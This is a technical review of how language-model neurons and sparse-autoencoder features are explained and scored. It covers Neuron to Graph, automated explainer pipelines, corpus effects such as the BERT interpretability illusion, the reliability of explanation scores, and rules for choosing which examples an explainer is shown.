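The trie correctly generalises to "a bottle with wine", since the ignore node accepts "with". But it predicts nothing for "a glass of red wine", because the ignore node matches "red" and the next token to the left is "of", which isn't on any path. An ignore node represents exactly one token, so each pattern fixes the distance between the important word and the pivot. The drawn graph would leave out this distance and show only "glass", "bottle" and "cup" leading to "wine", so most readers would expect it to cover "a glass of red wine".

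The trie lacks whatever in "She spilled a" raised the activation from 6 to 8, because pruning stopped before reaching it. It also has no pivot other than "wine", because the longer paper's substitution step replaces only context tokens. If the neuron responds equally to "a glass of champagne", N2G can capture this only if "champagne" is the pivot of another example.

### What the Eiffel Tower case shows

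Nanda's contrived "Tower" neuron, which needs "E" and "iff" before "Tower" but accepts any token in place of "el", shows a limitation of pruning. Pruning only removes tokens from the front, so it cannot drop "el" while keeping "E" and "iff". It returns all four tokens, which is the shortest ending that works but not the smallest set of tokens. Corruption corrects this by replacing "el" with padding. The replacement has no effect, so "el" becomes an ignore node.

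Corruption fails if two tokens can substitute for each other, for example if the neuron needs "E" and at least one of "iff" and "el".

| Tokens before "Tower" | Activation on "Tower" |
|---|---|
| "E", "iff", "el" | 10 |
| "iff", "el" | 0 |
| "E", padding, "el" | 10 |
| "E", "iff", padding | 10 |
| "E", padding, padding | 0 |

Pruning again returns all four tokens. Corrupting "iff" or "el" alone has no effect because the other is still there, so both have an importance of zero and become ignore nodes. The pattern becomes "E", any token, any token, "Tower", which predicts a strong activation in many places where the neuron would not activate. N2G never runs the test in the last row of the table, the only one that reveals the mistake.

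Pruning before corrupting prevents some of these errors. If the neuron needed any two of the three pieces of "Eiffel", pruning would stop at "iff el Tower". Corruption would then correctly identify both remaining pieces as necessary, but the trie would not include the combinations with "E".

Pruning can also miss a smaller set of tokens that includes one further away. For example, suppose "Paris" and "Tower" together are enough to activate the neuron, and the text is "In Paris, the Eiffel Tower". The program works leftwards from "Tower" and stops once it has included all of "Eiffel", because that reaches half the activation. It never tests "Paris", so it keeps four tokens when two would be enough.

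The sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues avoid the mistake with "iff" and "el" because tokens stay hidden while the search continues. Corrupting pairs of tokens as well as single ones would also fix the mistake, with less computation. A pruned text with ten context tokens has 45 pairs, so this would take 45 more runs of the model.

The high importance threshold causes a related problem. If two context words each contribute half of the activation, corrupting either one gives an importance of 0.5. Both are below the threshold of 0.75, so the workshop version would ignore both and predict a strong activation wherever the pivot appears. This could be one reason the graphs make many false predictions for neurons that combine evidence from several words.

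### How well the graphs predict activations

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model uses the SoLU activation function, which discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once. This tends to make individual neurons less polysemantic, so the test is easier than it would be on most language models.

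For each neuron, they randomly split the top 20 texts into ten for building the graph and ten for testing it. They counted the neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half of its maximum in the training data. They then calculated three scores:

- Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real.
- Recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

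Neuron to Graph compares N2G with two lookup tables built from the same ten texts. The token lookup predicts the highest activation it has recorded for a token, regardless of context. The n-gram lookup does the same but also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | N-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
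| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The F1 scores are averages over neurons, so they don't follow directly from the average precision and recall beside them.

N2G has the best F1 in every layer. Its advantage over the token lookup is largest in layer 1 and shrinks to 0.10 in layers 4 and 5. In layer 5, more than 60% of its predicted firings are wrong. The workshop paper reported slightly better results for most layers, with F1 falling from 0.74 to 0.42, but it used only 50 neurons per layer.

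Foote and colleagues explain the decline by noting that neurons in early layers mostly respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while those in later layers respond to more abstract patterns. Many different words can express such a pattern, and ten examples cover only some of those words.

The lookup tables support this explanation. The token lookup has a recall of 0.89 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 5, so about 19% of firings in layer 5 were on tokens that had not activated the neuron in any of the ten building texts. A method that never replaces the pivot misses these firings. N2G's recall in layer 5 is even lower, at 0.68, so it also rejects some correct pivots because their context doesn't match a stored path.

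The n-gram lookup has high precision (0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5) but finds few firings. Its recall doubles from 0.13 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 5. Foote and colleagues suggest that this is because later neurons need longer and more specific context. Near-copies among the top examples may also contribute. A recall of 0.26 means that about a quarter of the test firings came at the end of a six-token sequence that also appeared in the building texts, which would be surprising if the texts were on unrelated subjects. One of the workshop paper's graphs, for a layer 3 neuron, is about software licences, which are often copied word for word. A random split can put one copy in the building texts and another in the test texts, so that the test partly measures how well the lookup memorised the building texts.

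The method takes little compute. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours, or around nine seconds per neuron, on a single Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor.

### Why the test says little about ordinary text

All the test texts come from the neuron's top 20, so the scores measure how well a graph predicts strong activations in texts already known to contain them. Foote and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that this excludes weaker activations. A graph for the neuron that responds less strongly to chess notation than to legal Latin could leave out chess and still get a perfect score.

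False predictions are also a much bigger problem in ordinary text, where firings are rare. Suppose a million tokens include 100 firings, and a graph predicts 70 of them. If it also predicts a firing on one in a thousand of the other tokens, it makes about 1,000 false predictions. Its precision is then about 70 out of 1,070, or less than 7%.

In the workshop test, the graphs correctly predicted no firing for 99% to 100% of the tokens on which the neuron did not fire. If a graph wrongly predicted firing on even 1% of such tokens in ordinary text, its false predictions would far outnumber the neuron's real firings. The false prediction rate may be much lower in ordinary text, because a graph's pivot tokens are probably less common there than in the top examples, but neither paper measured it. Measuring it would require running the graphs once over randomly chosen texts and comparing their predictions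 with the neuron's real activations.

### What the graphs reveal

Pruning also shows how a neuron's activation depends on context. Foote and colleagues recorded the pivot's activation as they removed more and more of the preceding context, and called the resulting curve an activation trajectory. When they averaged the curves for 100 neurons in each layer, the average was shallower in later layers, which they took as evidence that later neurons need more context. The activation trajectory plays a similar role to the receptive fields that Zhou and colleagues measured for images.

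The averages are smooth, but the curve for a single neuron usually has distinct jumps. One neuron in layer 4 responds to text that resembles the list of categories at the end of an encyclopedia entry. Its activation depends on the five tokens of "category: reptiles" and on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as "Gekkonidae" (geckos). The distance between the two varies, but in each text the activation jumps where "idae" occurs, and "idae" has a high importance score. Truncation and corruption are different tests, so their agreement is good evidence that this token matters.

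The same neuron also shows how a graph can look more general than it is. Foote and colleagues note that the drawn graph leaves out the varying distance and keeps the essential information. But the program predicts from the trie, where "idae" at a distance of twelve tokens is a different path from "idae" at thirteen. The drawing may describe the neuron to a reader better than the F1 score suggests, since the score measures only the stricter trie.

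Some graphs have unconnected pieces, which can reveal polysemanticity. One has three, for phrases in Dutch ("de betrokken"), English ("a fun, over the top") and Swedish ("kollegers berättigade"). Reducing the examples to their important tokens makes the separation visible without an extra grouping step. However, separate pieces don't prove that the meanings are unrelated. A neuron that responds to the general idea of a drink would also have separate pieces for "wine" and "tea" if their contexts shared no tokens.

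The graphs can also be searched. Foote and colleagues looked for neurons whose graphs had the same token as both pivot and context, and found one that seems to activate on any repeated sequence, such as "a b … a b". Its graph lists many tokens that have nothing else in common. A person can work out the rule from the list, but the trie cannot represent "any token that appeared earlier", so it will miss repetitions of tokens it hasn't stored.

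Foote and colleagues also compared the graphs of every pair of neurons, about 170 million in total, and found 60 pairs that shared more than 90% of both their pivots and their context tokens. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 had identical graphs. This shows that the two neurons' top examples reduce to the same tokens, but not that the neurons behave identically, as Foote and colleagues say. Comparing their activations on a large sample of text would be a stronger test.

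DeepDecipher, a website from October 2023, made these graphs easier to use. It shows them alongside Neuroscope's top examples and explanations written by GPT-4, and provides all the data in a form that other programs can read (*DeepDecipher*, 2023).

### Scoring sparse autoencoders

The best-known later use of N2G was to compare whole sets of features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained SAEs of different sizes and used N2G to find out which ones produced features with simple explanations.

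They were concerned about explanations that are too broad. One feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly under an earlier method, in which GPT-4 predicts activations from a written description. That explanation has good recall but poor precision. Measuring precision properly with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive, because it means checking many texts on which the explanation predicts an activation. They used a modified N2G instead, because matching token patterns takes almost no compute.

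For each feature, they used up to 16 randomly chosen activations above zero to build the patterns, and another 16 to measure recall. They found the shortest ending of each text that preserved at least half the activation, then turned the positions they could replace with padding into wildcards. They also inserted a padding token at the beginning to see whether the feature depended on a token's absolute position. Their description doesn't include a substitution step.

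Sampling at random is an important improvement because the patterns have to cover typical activations as well as the strongest ones. It also makes the task harder, because any activation above zero counts, including weak ones that may be little more than noise.

One feature responded to words like "pranks" and "puns". Its patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right but missed nearly half the activations. Another feature responded to digits in dates, times and codes, and its patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Strings of digits rarely repeat exactly, so patterns made from 16 examples are nearly useless for such a feature, even if a person could describe it in a few words.

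For GPT-2 small, N2G generally explained features better when the SAE had more features and fewer were active at a time. The exception was an SAE with 2,048 features, 512 of them active at a time. Many of its features were active so often that almost any pattern would be right much of the time. Gao and colleagues call this a weakness of scores that measure only whether a feature is active, not how strongly.

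They also compared TopK and ReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU SAE sets only negative values to zero and relies on a penalty during training to keep most features inactive. For SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity, recall was more than 1.5 times as high with TopK, while precision was slightly lower, at over 0.9 times the ReLU value. Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations. This is plausible, because weak activations that follow no pattern would lower recall.

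A higher N2G score doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE. Allowing more active features made token patterns less accurate, but up to a point it improved two other measures: how well a single feature could identify a known property, such as the sentiment of a text, and how few output tokens each feature affected. Earlier layers also had better N2G scores, while later layers did better on the other two measures. N2G partly measures how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, which may not be what makes the feature useful.

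Gao and colleagues also tested all the explanations together. They replaced every feature's activation with the value N2G predicted, scaled to fit the real activations as closely as possible, and used the SAE to turn the result back into the vectors GPT-2 works with. With the best SAEs, GPT-2 predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. But the replacement lost most of the information the SAE had preserved. They said N2G could capture only very simple patterns, and called for more expressive explanations that still take little compute to check.

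### Rules that token deletion cannot find

More recent work has tested patterns as N2G does but found them differently. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features from the attention layers of GPT-2 small. They derived rules directly from the weights that determine which tokens attend to each other and what information passes between them.

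Their basic rule is a skip-gram, which requires one token to appear anywhere before another. For example, one feature activates on "then" if "If" came earlier. Allowing any distance between the tokens removes the restriction that prevented the trie in the worked example from recognising "a glass of red wine".

Like Foote and colleagues, they tested whether the rules could predict when a feature is active, and reported precision, recall and F1. But for each feature they combined the 100 texts with the highest activations with 100 random texts on which the activation was zero, and used half to find rules and half to test them. This at least checks the rules against texts that don't activate the feature. The even split still makes activations far more common than in ordinary text, and moderate activations are missing. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of features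 well, although the rules fitted less well in higher layers, as N2G's patterns had.

Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, in which a token suppresses a feature. One feature seems to activate at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the activation falls. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a suppressing token, and average activation was lower on those texts. It is unclear exactly how common such rules are, because the paper gives several figures, from over a quarter of features in the abstract to a majority of skip-gram features in the results.

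Top examples are a poor place to look for suppressing tokens, because a text that contains one is less likely to reach the top 20. Even if one occurs in a pruned text, corrupting that token raises the activation, so its importance is negative and N2G turns it into an ignore node. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the suppression by adding one to four copies of the suppressing token to the front of texts that activated a feature. The activation fell further with each copy.

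A few features depended on how often a word appeared. One tended to activate more strongly when "games" occurred several times. Corrupting one of four occurrences might reduce the activation only slightly, so N2G could easily ignore all four.

Foote and colleagues had suggested moving from exact tokens to more abstract concepts. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a pattern language that can express such concepts, though they did not build it on N2G. A pattern can require an exact string, any form of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring"), or any member of a category, such as colours or flowers. It can also combine these in sequence, offer alternatives, or restrict a match to a context such as politics. The three paths in the worked example could become a single pattern that matches a drinks container, then "of", then "wine". This pattern would also cover "carafe"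 and "jug", which N2G would find only if they appeared in the examples or among BERT's suggestions.

An explainer model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote these patterns from each feature's top ten examples. They were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions on the tests Boggust and colleagues used. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that produce plain English. But a program can't decide whether "carafe" is a drinks container without a language model, so each check needs one. N2G appealed to Gao and colleagues because it takes little compute, and these patterns lose that advantage. The explainer model is also given the examples without any measurements of what happens when a token is missing.

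## How the choice of corpus and the random draw change the picture

Pruning, corruption and substitution all start from a list of top examples, and that list depends on which texts the researcher searched. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten texts, picked at random from a neuron's top twenty in a single corpus. A different corpus or a different random draw might have produced a different graph for the same neuron. Studies of BERT and sparse autoencoders give some idea of how much the choice of texts matters.

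### A BERT neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) is the best-known warning about the choice of corpus. The researchers searched four sets of sentences: Quora questions, trivia-like questions paired with possible answers, Wikipedia, and books. For each neuron, they collected the sentences with the highest activations in each set, and annotators looked for patterns in the lists.

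Neuron 221 became the standard example of how the choice of corpus can change what a neuron appears to represent. The trivia questions that activated it most were about song lyrics. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events or began with dates, and those from books described someone taking an object out of a container. An annotator who saw only one of these lists would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

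Each of these neurons was one number in the final layer's vector for the special token that BERT places at the start of every input, not a feed-forward neuron as in the earlier sections. Its activation therefore belongs to the sentence as a whole, and there is no pivot token to cut the sentence back to.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221, and annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Random directions, which mix many neurons, produced the same illusion.

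Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each sentence's vector is a point in space, and a neuron corresponds to a direction in that space. The neuron's top examples are the points furthest in that direction. BERT tends to place similar sentences close together, so these points are often neighbours and share a theme. This can happen for almost any direction, including a random one. The second cause was that a typical corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Another corpus has different sentences furthest in the same direction, so the theme changes. They also considered annotator error, since people can see patterns that aren't there.

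*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives another reason for the illusion. Looking only at highly activating inputs measures recall but not precision. If most of the top Wikipedia sentences contain dates, the label "dates" covers most of the strong activations. Its precision depends on the share of all sentences with dates that activate the neuron, which the top list can't show. An annotator could have checked this without a second corpus by measuring the neuron's activation on Wikipedia sentences that contain dates.

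### Searching the training data

In Nanda's reading, the BERT neuron really does respond to several properties, but more strongly to some than to others. Roughly,

*a*(*x*) ≈ *c*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *c*₂*p*₂(*x*) + …

where *pⱼ*(*x*) is how strongly property *j* is present in text *x*, and *cⱼ* is how much that property contributes to the neuron. Suppose song lyrics contribute 10, dates 8 and containers 6. A corpus with plenty of lyrics yields a list about lyrics. One without lyrics yields a list about dates, and one with neither yields a list about containers. Each corpus shows only the strongest pattern that it happens to contain.

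This view is more hopeful than the geometric one. If Nanda is right, all three lists are correct but incomplete, and together they describe the neuron better. If the geometry explains most of the effect, some of the patterns may be accidents of which sentences lay at the edge of each corpus. A researcher could test this by writing new sentences about lyrics, dates and containers in a similar style, and checking whether each kind activates the neuron more than unrelated sentences do.

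Nanda suggested always searching the model's training distribution as a partial remedy. This rules out patterns from text that the model never learned to handle. But BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, the sources of two of the three conflicting lists. Combining the two sources would not resolve the conflict, because the stronger pattern would fill the list, just as legal Latin crowded out chess notation in the earlier example. Finding the weaker pattern requires sampling at lower activation levels or grouping a larger pool of examples.

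A large model's training data runs to trillions of tokens, so any search covers only a sample, and many developers don't publish the data. Users also give models text unlike anything in the training data, and a researcher who wants to monitor a feature in use needs to know what it does on that text. It is at least informative to compare the lists of activating examples from separate corpora, as Nanda proposed for models trained on a mix of web text and Python code.

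### Four scores for one explanation

Bolukbasi and colleagues relied on people to judge the lists. With explainer models, researchers can repeat the process for hundreds of features and compare the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for SAE features in two language models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times as large.

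The experiment used 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each from a corpus. For each feature, an explainer model, usually Google's Gemini Flash, read up to ten activating texts and wrote a description of one or two sentences. Gemini Flash then scored the description in four ways.

- **Simulation:** the judge predicts the feature's activations from the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score means the predictions tend to run the wrong way.
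- **Detection:** the judge sorts ten top activating texts from ten random texts on which the feature is inactive. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. The scale is the same as for detection.
- **Purity:** the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score, from 0 to 1, is high if the texts that express it are also the ones with the highest activations.

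They then varied one choice at a time. They used four corpora: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and program code from GitHub. To study the random draw, they used only the Pile and ran the explainer five times per feature, each time on ten texts picked at random from the feature's top 100. They also compared two explainer models, three rewordings of each description, and three types of SAE. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment, all from one layer of each model.

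### What an intraclass correlation measures

If a score measures something about a feature, the same feature should get a similar score each time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses how far this is true:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score varies across repeated measurements. The ICC is 1 if each feature's score stays the same across repeats and the features differ from one another. It is 0.5 if scores vary as much across repeats as they do between features. van der Ben and colleagues called values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

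| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

*ICC on Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B.*

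Rewording a description made little difference to its simulation and detection scores. Every score had poor reliability on both models when the corpus or the random draw changed. Fuzzing scores had poor reliability even when only the wording changed, which suggests that they depend on phrasing as well as meaning.

A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy, or that the features hardly differ. Detection may have the second problem. With ten texts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, the score can change only in steps of 0.05. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average score was between 0.61 and 0.63, and the standard deviation between features was about 0.06, barely more than one step. A measure this coarse can't rank features reliably, even if each score is nearly right.

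### What changes between draws

According to the main text of the paper, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and for 67% of the variance in purity on Pythia and 62% on Apertus. The detailed results give 50%, 63% and 62%. Either way, the draw was the largest source of variation for both scores. The choice of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia.

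The shares for corpus, draw, explainer, wording and type of SAE add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between the features themselves. They are therefore best read as shares of the variation that these five choices produce.

The average scores for each draw are also odd.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
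| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The average scores differ widely between draws, and they rise and fall together on two models that have no features in common. If the draws were independent for each of a couple of hundred features, the averages should be nearly the same each time. Something about each draw must therefore have shifted the scores of many features at once. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so taken texts from the same positions in every top 100.

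A shift like this distorts the ICC. Suppose three features score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one draw, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in the next. Their order and spacing are unchanged, but the version of the ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws is −0.6, because it treats the shift as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version "invalid and misleading" when the measurements contain a systematic shift. They recommend also reporting a consistency version, which ignores the shift and would be 1 in this example.

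With the shift removed, the consistency of the simulation scores is still very poor. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a consistency ICC of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

The rankings support the same conclusion, and a shift that affects all features equally can't change a ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues took the ten best-scoring features from each draw. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of features in both by the number in either, then divided the result by the value expected for random lists, so 1 means chance. For simulation, the result was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. On Pythia, two top tens shared about a third of a feature on average. When only the wording changed, by contrast, the top tens for detection shared about nine of their ten features. So a researcher who used simulation scores from one draw to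 pick the ten best-explained features for further study would probably have picked ten different ones from the next draw.

The variation between the five draws doesn't show that the features are unstable, because the model, the SAE, the corpus and the top 100 texts were the same each time. For feature 2208 on Pythia, all five descriptions were about algebraic equations and three were identical, yet those three had simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. That difference must come from the scoring, and van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the texts used for scoring.

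The small corpus may have made the random draw matter more. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the 10,000 Pile texts, only 143 had at least ten activating texts. If the draws came from the same texts, the "top 100" for many features was either much shorter than 100 or padded with texts on which the feature was barely active. One draw might then contain two texts on which the feature was clearly active, while another contained none. Searching more text would fix this, so the figures probably overstate how much the draw matters in a large database such as Neuronpedia.

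Averaging over many features doesn't remove the problem if a draw shifts them all. Scoring one SAE with draw 2 and another with draw 4 would give average simulation scores more than 0.6 apart, even if the two SAEs were equally good. With everything else held fixed, van der Ben and colleagues found only small to medium differences between types of SAE. The largest on Pythia was a difference of 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores between two types, whose fuzzing scores were practically the same. They recommend repeating the draw before comparing SAEs, and distrusting scores with an ICC below 0.5 or top lists that overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

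### What changes between corpora

Results for different corpora are harder to interpret because a feature can be specific to one domain. If a feature responds to legal citations, its description should score well on court rulings and poorly on program code. A low ICC between those corpora would correctly reflect the feature's specificity.

van der Ben and colleagues therefore point to the Pile and C4, which they treat as general web text. They report that the top tens from these two corpora overlapped less than chance on both models, with a ratio of 0.68, and conclude that domain differences can't explain the disagreement. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. In their detailed results, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and the corresponding figure for Apertus is 0.97. The Pile also contains program code and scientific papers, which are much rarer in C4, so some features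 may well be active in one and not the other. Comparing two separate samples of the Pile would be a cleaner test, since any disagreement between them would have to come from sampling.

The descriptions themselves are more revealing than the scores. Feature 63699 on Apertus looks a lot like neuron 221 in BERT.

| Corpus | Description of feature 63699 (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
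| C4 | physical properties or characteristics of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 |
| GitHub code | assembly language code, including comments | 0.82 |

Every description scores well because the judge tests each one on texts from the corpus used to produce it. Van der Ben and colleagues list this feature as an example of stability. The score is stable, but a researcher who searched only Wikipedia would get a high-scoring description that doesn't help recognise the feature in code. Testing the Wikipedia description on texts from the Pile would reveal this.

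Some of the descriptions may also reflect the corpus more than the feature. The paper shows four features, two from each model, with their descriptions from all four corpora. For three of them, the description from GitHub is about assembly language. Three of four features from two different models are unlikely to all respond to assembly language. Assembly code is probably so unlike the other programs in the sample that it lies at the edge in many directions at once, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' geometric explanation would predict.

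The fourth feature's description is about bacteria and infection on the Pile, diseases on C4 and Wikipedia, and computer viruses on GitHub. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents a broad idea of viruses or infection, so it could have a single meaning after all. Minimal examples could help test this. If the GitHub texts all reduced to the word "virus", the feature might be responding to a word that medicine and computing share. If they reduced to other words, such as "infected" or "spreads", the broader idea would be more plausible.

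Automatic comparison can make unrelated descriptions look similar. van der Ben and colleagues turned each description into a vector and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The average was 0.89 between draws on Pythia and 0.84 between corpora. They conclude that descriptions can stay similar while scores vary. But another Apertus feature had descriptions about titles, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, and their average similarity was still 0.81. An average of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that descriptions agree.

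### Telling a bad feature from a bad explanation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score may mean either that the feature has no coherent pattern or that the explainer model missed the pattern. Different scoring methods can also rate the same explanation differently. Their tool shows a researcher descriptions from three explainers, along with three scores and the activating texts. The researcher then decides whether the description is good, the explainer missed something such as a shared word ending or topic, or the feature is noisy. A classifier extends these judgements to features nobody has inspected. In a case study with three experts, the tool covered 16,384 features.

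The tool uses agreement between explainers as a sign that a description is reliable, although Kim and colleagues warn that explainers may share biases. Three explainers given the same top examples also share a corpus. If they were given only the Wikipedia list for neuron 221, all three would probably give "historical dates" as the description.

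## Comparing rules for which examples to show

Researchers usually show an explainer model between ten and forty texts for a feature that may be active in thousands, so even after choosing a corpus, they have to decide which texts to show. The simplest rule is to take the texts where the feature is most active. Researchers also sample at random, take equal numbers from each level of activation, or combine these rules.

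### The rules on one invented feature

Suppose a feature responds strongly to legal Latin and less strongly to chess notation, like the one in the earlier example. It is also weakly active on many texts that have nothing obvious in common. A search finds 1,000 activating texts, with peak activations between 0 and 10:

- 100 texts between 7.5 and 10, all legal Latin
- 200 texts between 5 and 7.5, all chess notation
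- 700 texts below 5, with no clear pattern, 500 of them below 2.5

An experimenter wants 20 examples. On average, the rules give the following mixes.

| Rule | Legal Latin | Chess | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 at random | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 from each quartile | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 from each of four bands of equal width | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 strongest and 10 at random | 11 | 2 | 7 |

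The random and quartile rules show the same mix of texts on average, because each quartile holds a quarter of the activating texts, regardless of how strongly they activate the neuron, and the quartile rule takes five from each. The quartile rule only makes an unrepresentative sample less likely. A sample of twenty texts contains no Latin about 12% of the time under the random rule and about 8% of the time under the quartile rule.

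Bands of equal width change the mix of examples, because as many are drawn from the 100 texts in the top band as from the 500 in the bottom one. Papers often describe both rules as sampling "across the activation range", which doesn't show which rule they used. Among other variants, PRISM samples by percentile, and CircuitLens samples in inverse proportion to frequency.

### Where the rules came from

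Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard pipeline in 2023. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a GPT-2 neuron was active, together with the activations, and asked for a short explanation. They then used GPT-4 to score the explanation by simulation. Later studies usually computed this score on a mix of top and random texts. Including the top texts makes the score less noisy when only a few texts are used, but it also biases it towards strong activations.

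In the same year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* took the explainer's examples from different parts of the activation range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adopted this approach and compared it with the alternatives.

### Top, random and quantile sampling compared

Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of text, mostly from the web. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed. They chose the forty excerpts from the strongest activations, at random from all activations, or in fixed numbers from each quantile.

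They scored the descriptions on more than 500 features. Each test used 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 excerpts on which the feature was inactive. Besides detection and fuzzing, they used an embedding score, which needs no judge model. A small model turns the description and the excerpts into vectors. The score is the chance that a random activating excerpt is closer to the description than a random inactive one.

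| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers per quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (another feature's description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

*Median scores; 0.5 is chance.*

Random and quantile sampling scored almost the same, as the invented feature would suggest. Both did better than top examples on fuzzing and detection, but worse on the embedding score. Top examples may do better on the embedding score because they tend to produce descriptions that name a subject, and a subject is easier to match by similarity than a grammatical pattern.

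The differences between the rules are small. The detection gap is 0.02, while scores for the middle half of features span at least 0.2 under every rule. Showing forty examples instead of ten raised median detection from 0.71 to 0.74, and using Llama 70B instead of Llama 8B as the explainer raised it from 0.70 to 0.74. So the sampling rule matters about as much as either of these choices, at least on average.

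The choice of examples can matter far more for a single feature. Given only top examples, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". With examples from the whole distribution, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to depend partly on a string of letters, which is hard to notice when every example is about buffers.

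For another feature, however, top examples produced the better description. The explainer described the feature as food, often leftovers, and this description scored 0.89 on detection. With random examples, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That description would fit almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.54. Weak activations can broaden a description that is too narrow, but they can also obscure a pattern that is clear in the strong ones.

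Paulo and colleagues found the same trade-off across features. Descriptions based on top examples led to fewer false positives on inactive excerpts but more misses on activating ones, especially at low activations. Testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this weakness.

Their own test probably favours broad descriptions, though. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive excerpts cover many topics and seldom contain the token a feature responds to. They would therefore rarely show that a description is too broad, like "stop" for the earlier "don't stop" feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in certain contexts, and suggest testing descriptions on texts that activate similar features instead.

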